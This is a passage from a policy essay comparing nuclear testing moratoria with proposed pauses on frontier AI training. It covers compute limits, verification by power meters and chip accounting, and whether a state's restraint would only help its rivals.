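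Other proposals concern the training of the largest models, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's numerical settings, called weights, until it performs well. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In October 2026 more than two dozen academics proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

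Few of these proposals are unilateral. The hardwired pause needs the cooperation of the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines. The campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that China would also sign, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The record of the nuclear moratoria provides little evidence about whether governments could negotiate such agreements.

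The companies' own steps are closer to a moratorium. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it look more like deliberate restraint than the pauses that followed accidents earlier in the year. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

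### What scholars make of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm and the fact that both technologies have civilian and military uses. They also list large differences: AI is software, it changes faster, companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger.

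Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it offers concepts, widens the range of policies people will consider and warns of mistakes. One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but supporters of an AI moratorium also have to show that rivals could detect a breach and would have a reason to respond with restraint.

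Critics doubt that nuclear moratoria can serve as a model for AI. Knowledge of AI can be copied without limit, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials found in a few places, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability that states compete for through chips, factories and talent.

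Cleobury accepts that AI is "an enabler, not a weapon" but thinks this favours moratoria, because a state can promise to respect a principle without counting anything. The institute's objection is weaker against a halt in a particular activity than against a treaty limiting numbers of weapons. Testing moratoria worked without a count of warheads because testing is a recognisable activity that a state could stop, but AI has few such activities.

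### Tests, plutonium and training runs

The testing moratoria are a poor guide to detecting breaches of almost any AI pledge. Distant instruments can record a full-scale nuclear test, but a breach of a pledge on military AI may be only a change of software. Two drones could look identical even if only one needs an operator's permission to fire, and an engineer could remove that requirement with an update.

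The production of fissile material is a better comparison. Reactors and data centres both serve civilian and military customers, run for months at a time and make a product that remains after they stop. Halting plutonium production leaves existing plutonium available for weapons, just as halting training leaves finished models in use. But chips become outdated within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia. A trained model is a file that its owner can keep indefinitely and copy at almost no cost. Hatz notes that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights.

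The dispute over stocks would probably return too. If every country stopped making advanced chips, American companies would keep a large supply and Chinese companies, which are short of them, a small one. China could then object, as Pakistan does about plutonium. The hardwired pause proposal would deal with this by phasing out old chips as new ones arrive, so the country with the most chips would have to give up the most.

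Governments own nuclear weapons programmes, so Gorbachev and Mitterrand could stop testing by giving an order. The most capable AI systems belong mainly to companies, and *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that these companies can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. An American president who wanted a lasting halt would probably need an act of Congress. That would take longer than an announcement, but it could also make the halt harder to abandon, as the 1992 law shows. A company can stop its own work at once, but its promise to do so gives other governments no legal claim, because the rule of international law that can make a public statement binding applies to states.

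AI programmes are still growing, which also counts against reciprocation. Bidgood and Revill think reciprocation is more likely when programmes on both sides have levelled off. France and China stopped testing once they had the results they wanted, but AI developers have no comparable finishing point because each model helps them build the next. A pledge with a fixed end date could also encourage developers to prepare for a race. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse would use the waiting time to prepare for a larger effort. The Soviet Union made similar preparations before it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961.

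An AI pause can be reversed faster than a nuclear testing moratorium. Developers save copies of an unfinished model during training, so a company that keeps its chips and staff can resume a paused run within days, whereas the United States would need six to ten months to carry out a simple nuclear test. A pause is therefore a weak signal of peaceful intent, since a hostile state could also pause and lose little. But a state that paused could react quickly if it discovered a breach, which Kennedy could not do in 1961. It would still have lost the training time its rival had used.

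### How large a forbidden run would be

A pledge to restrict training needs a limit, which most proposals express as an amount of computation. Suppose a state promises that nobody on its territory will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but does useful work 40 per cent of the time, because it often waits for data, and that the run lasts 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). These are round figures for illustration.

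10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10²¹ operations per chip

10²⁷ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) = about 320,000 chips

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 450 megawatts, close to half the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* similarly estimates that a run well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

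A state could not easily hide a large AI data center, because satellite images would show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. The images would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions with an existing one (inference). An operator planning to cheat would therefore have little reason to hide the building, but would need a convincing false account of how it was using the chips.

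It could also make the run less conspicuous by spreading it over a full year, which would cut the requirement to about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts. The 90-day run could instead be divided among 64 sites with 5,000 chips each, drawing seven megawatts per site. The sites would have to exchange large amounts of data and would probably work less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a covert programme to distribute its training this way. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres.

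### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The next table assumes, again for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed every year while the chips stay the same.

| Years after the pledge | Operations needed to match the original 10²⁷ run | Chips for a 90-day run | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 |
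| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 80,000 | 112 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 56 |

After three years, a developer could build the kind of model the pledge was meant to prevent with an eighth of the permitted computation. A run just under the limit would produce a model that would originally have taken eight times as much computation. Finke therefore says that a cap on computation would not pause AI development. Faster chips would add to the problem, since developers would need fewer of them to do the same work.

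A limit on training can also miss improvements made after training. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that some models give better answers when they compute for longer after receiving a question, so their abilities can grow without a new training run.

The state could lower the limit each year to keep up, but each reduction would require another concession from its companies, and monitors would have to watch more and smaller sites. Amodei would rather limit what models can do. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would let regulators block the training or use of models that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. He did not propose values for the thresholds. Such limits are closer to the danger, but a foreign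 government would need access to a model to know whether it had crossed one.

The test ban negotiators avoided a similar problem by setting the limit at zero. A limit of zero is not practical for AI training, because universities and small companies train modest models all the time. The hardwired pause is an attempt to base the limit on a different distinction of kind, between chips that can train new models and chips that cannot. Schelling would probably have preferred that to the arbitrary number 10²⁷. The pause would work only if engineers could not find a way to train on the restricted chips, and replacing the chips already in use would take years.

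### How a rival could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips did
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
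- national intelligence

States could use the last three fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. The technical methods need substantial research before they could withstand such a government.

Most of these methods also assume that the monitored state agrees to oversight. A unilateral moratorium gives a rival no right to interview engineers or attach a meter. The rival would have only its own intelligence and any evidence the pledging state offered. That state could, for example, let foreign specialists install and seal power meters at its largest data centres, much as the Soviet Academy of Sciences let in American seismologists in 1986.

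Recent research suggests that such meters might be useful. During a large training run, the chips compute together, then pause to exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls about once a second. Serving users, known as inference, does not produce this regular pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power drawn by a single Nvidia chip 930 times and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and a detector prepared for such disguises caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time.

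A meter at the entrance to a data centre would be easier to install and protect than one on each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96 per cent of unconcealed training runs. They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but over a day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small trials, this method also required about two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model. If the same were true at full scale, the hidden run in the example would take at least 600,000 chips.

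Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings could expose a well-resourced state. Newer results are more encouraging, but they come from a single chip and a computer model, not a working data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. The simulated meter gave a false alarm in one case in a thousand. If that rate applied to each site every day, 100 monitored sites would produce about 36 false alarms a year. Governments would have to decide how to investigate them, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on even a handful of inspections.

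Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty by accounting for how the chips' time was used. The operator would keep a register of every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample to check it. If they could account for 95 per cent of the chip time at a site with 320,000 chips, the remaining 5 per cent would be enough to complete a forbidden run in about five years. In a country with ten such sites, the unexplained time would be equivalent to 160,000 chips, enough to finish the run in six months. Estimates of past plutonium production have the same weakness.

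Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips that can exchange data freely with one another but can send out little more than the text of their answers. Such groups could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Rebuilding the connections would take time, so a state that restricted them voluntarily would make its pledge more believable. This would be a milder version of France's demolition of its plutonium and uranium plants.

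Better monitoring has its own drawback, according to Daley. An inspector who learns how a country uses its chips also learns how fast it could expand its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The country therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can point to that doubt and demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear of spying. American critics of a test ban used decoupling in much the same way.

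Daley proposes asking for less at first. In his example, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but would not have to forgo them. He also wants specialists from both countries to test monitoring equipment before any treaty talks. Seismologists did this for two decades before the test ban treaty, but Daley wants it done much faster. IFP, an American research institute, similarly recommends using the new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

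### Three possible pledges

The pledges compared here differ in what they would reveal about the state that made them and in how far others could check them.

| Pledge | What it would signal | What a rival could see | Possible evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Little, because it mostly restates existing policy | Nothing | A description of launch procedures |
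| No autonomous weapons against people | More, because armed forces want such weapons | The weapon and its effects, but seldom who chose the target | Records of operators' decisions |
| No training above a set limit | Most, if it stops a planned run | Chips, buildings and power use | Sealed meters and an account of chip use |

A pledge on nuclear launch is the easiest to obtain. Cleobury would like the five recognised nuclear powers to make it together and the UN Security Council to endorse it. A rival would learn little from it, since software could still decide what counted as an attack. Saltini's moratorium would mean more because it would cover that decision, but no government is likely to let others inspect its command system to prove that it complied.

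A state would give up more by promising not to use autonomous weapons against people, since armies value weapons that still work when the enemy jams their radio links. The state could keep records showing that an operator approved each attack, and release some if accused of a breach. But it would control the records itself, and in wartime it would have good reasons to keep them secret. A breach might come to light only through a captured weapon or, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme, a defector.

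The pledge on training would be the best signal of the three and the easiest to check. A hostile state seeking a decisive lead in AI would find it hard to give up its largest training runs, and in Kydd's model that difficulty makes the signal informative. But once better methods let developers achieve the same results below the pledge's limit, a hostile state could keep the pledge without sacrificing anything, so keeping it would no longer be evidence of a state's intentions. A state could address this by making the pledge for six months or a year and setting a new limit at each renewal.

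### Whether restraint only helps rivals

Opponents of AI arms control fear that a rival would use a pause to catch up. NIPP argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas, so it gains by slowing others down while it tries to speed up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that states invest so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power. Supporters of limits share part of the worry. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, believes that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind, and that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them".

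Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a complete American halt of six months would use up nearly all of that lead, while six months at half speed would shorten it by only three months. So even on the critics' assumption, the loss depends on how much a state slows down and for how long.

The assumption may also be wrong. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers save time by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that have already worked and avoiding failed experiments. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American computing would shrink the American lead but probably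 not eliminate it, and that holding back finished models might not reduce it at all. These are one analyst's estimates. Holding back a release also does not stop a company from developing more capable models in private.

A state can also make its restraint conditional, as Russia has done with nuclear testing. It could promise to stay below a limit as long as no other country exceeded it, and set a notice period for resuming. Finke suggests four months for an international agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A notice period would help against a rival that had to build a new site, but would do more harm than good against one that could secretly switch an existing site from inference to training. The state would therefore want to be free to resume as soon as it had good evidence of a breach. It would also have to decide beforehand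 what evidence was good enough, or a false alarm could end the moratorium.

The objection is much weaker for pledges that protect the state making them. A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear launches is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do. The objection is strongest for pledges about training, where its force depends on how much a lead matters. If a few months' advantage could bring lasting dominance, the leading state would have little reason to slow down or even to declare its training runs, as Daley acknowledges. If rivals would soon catch up anyway, a short conditional halt would risk much less.
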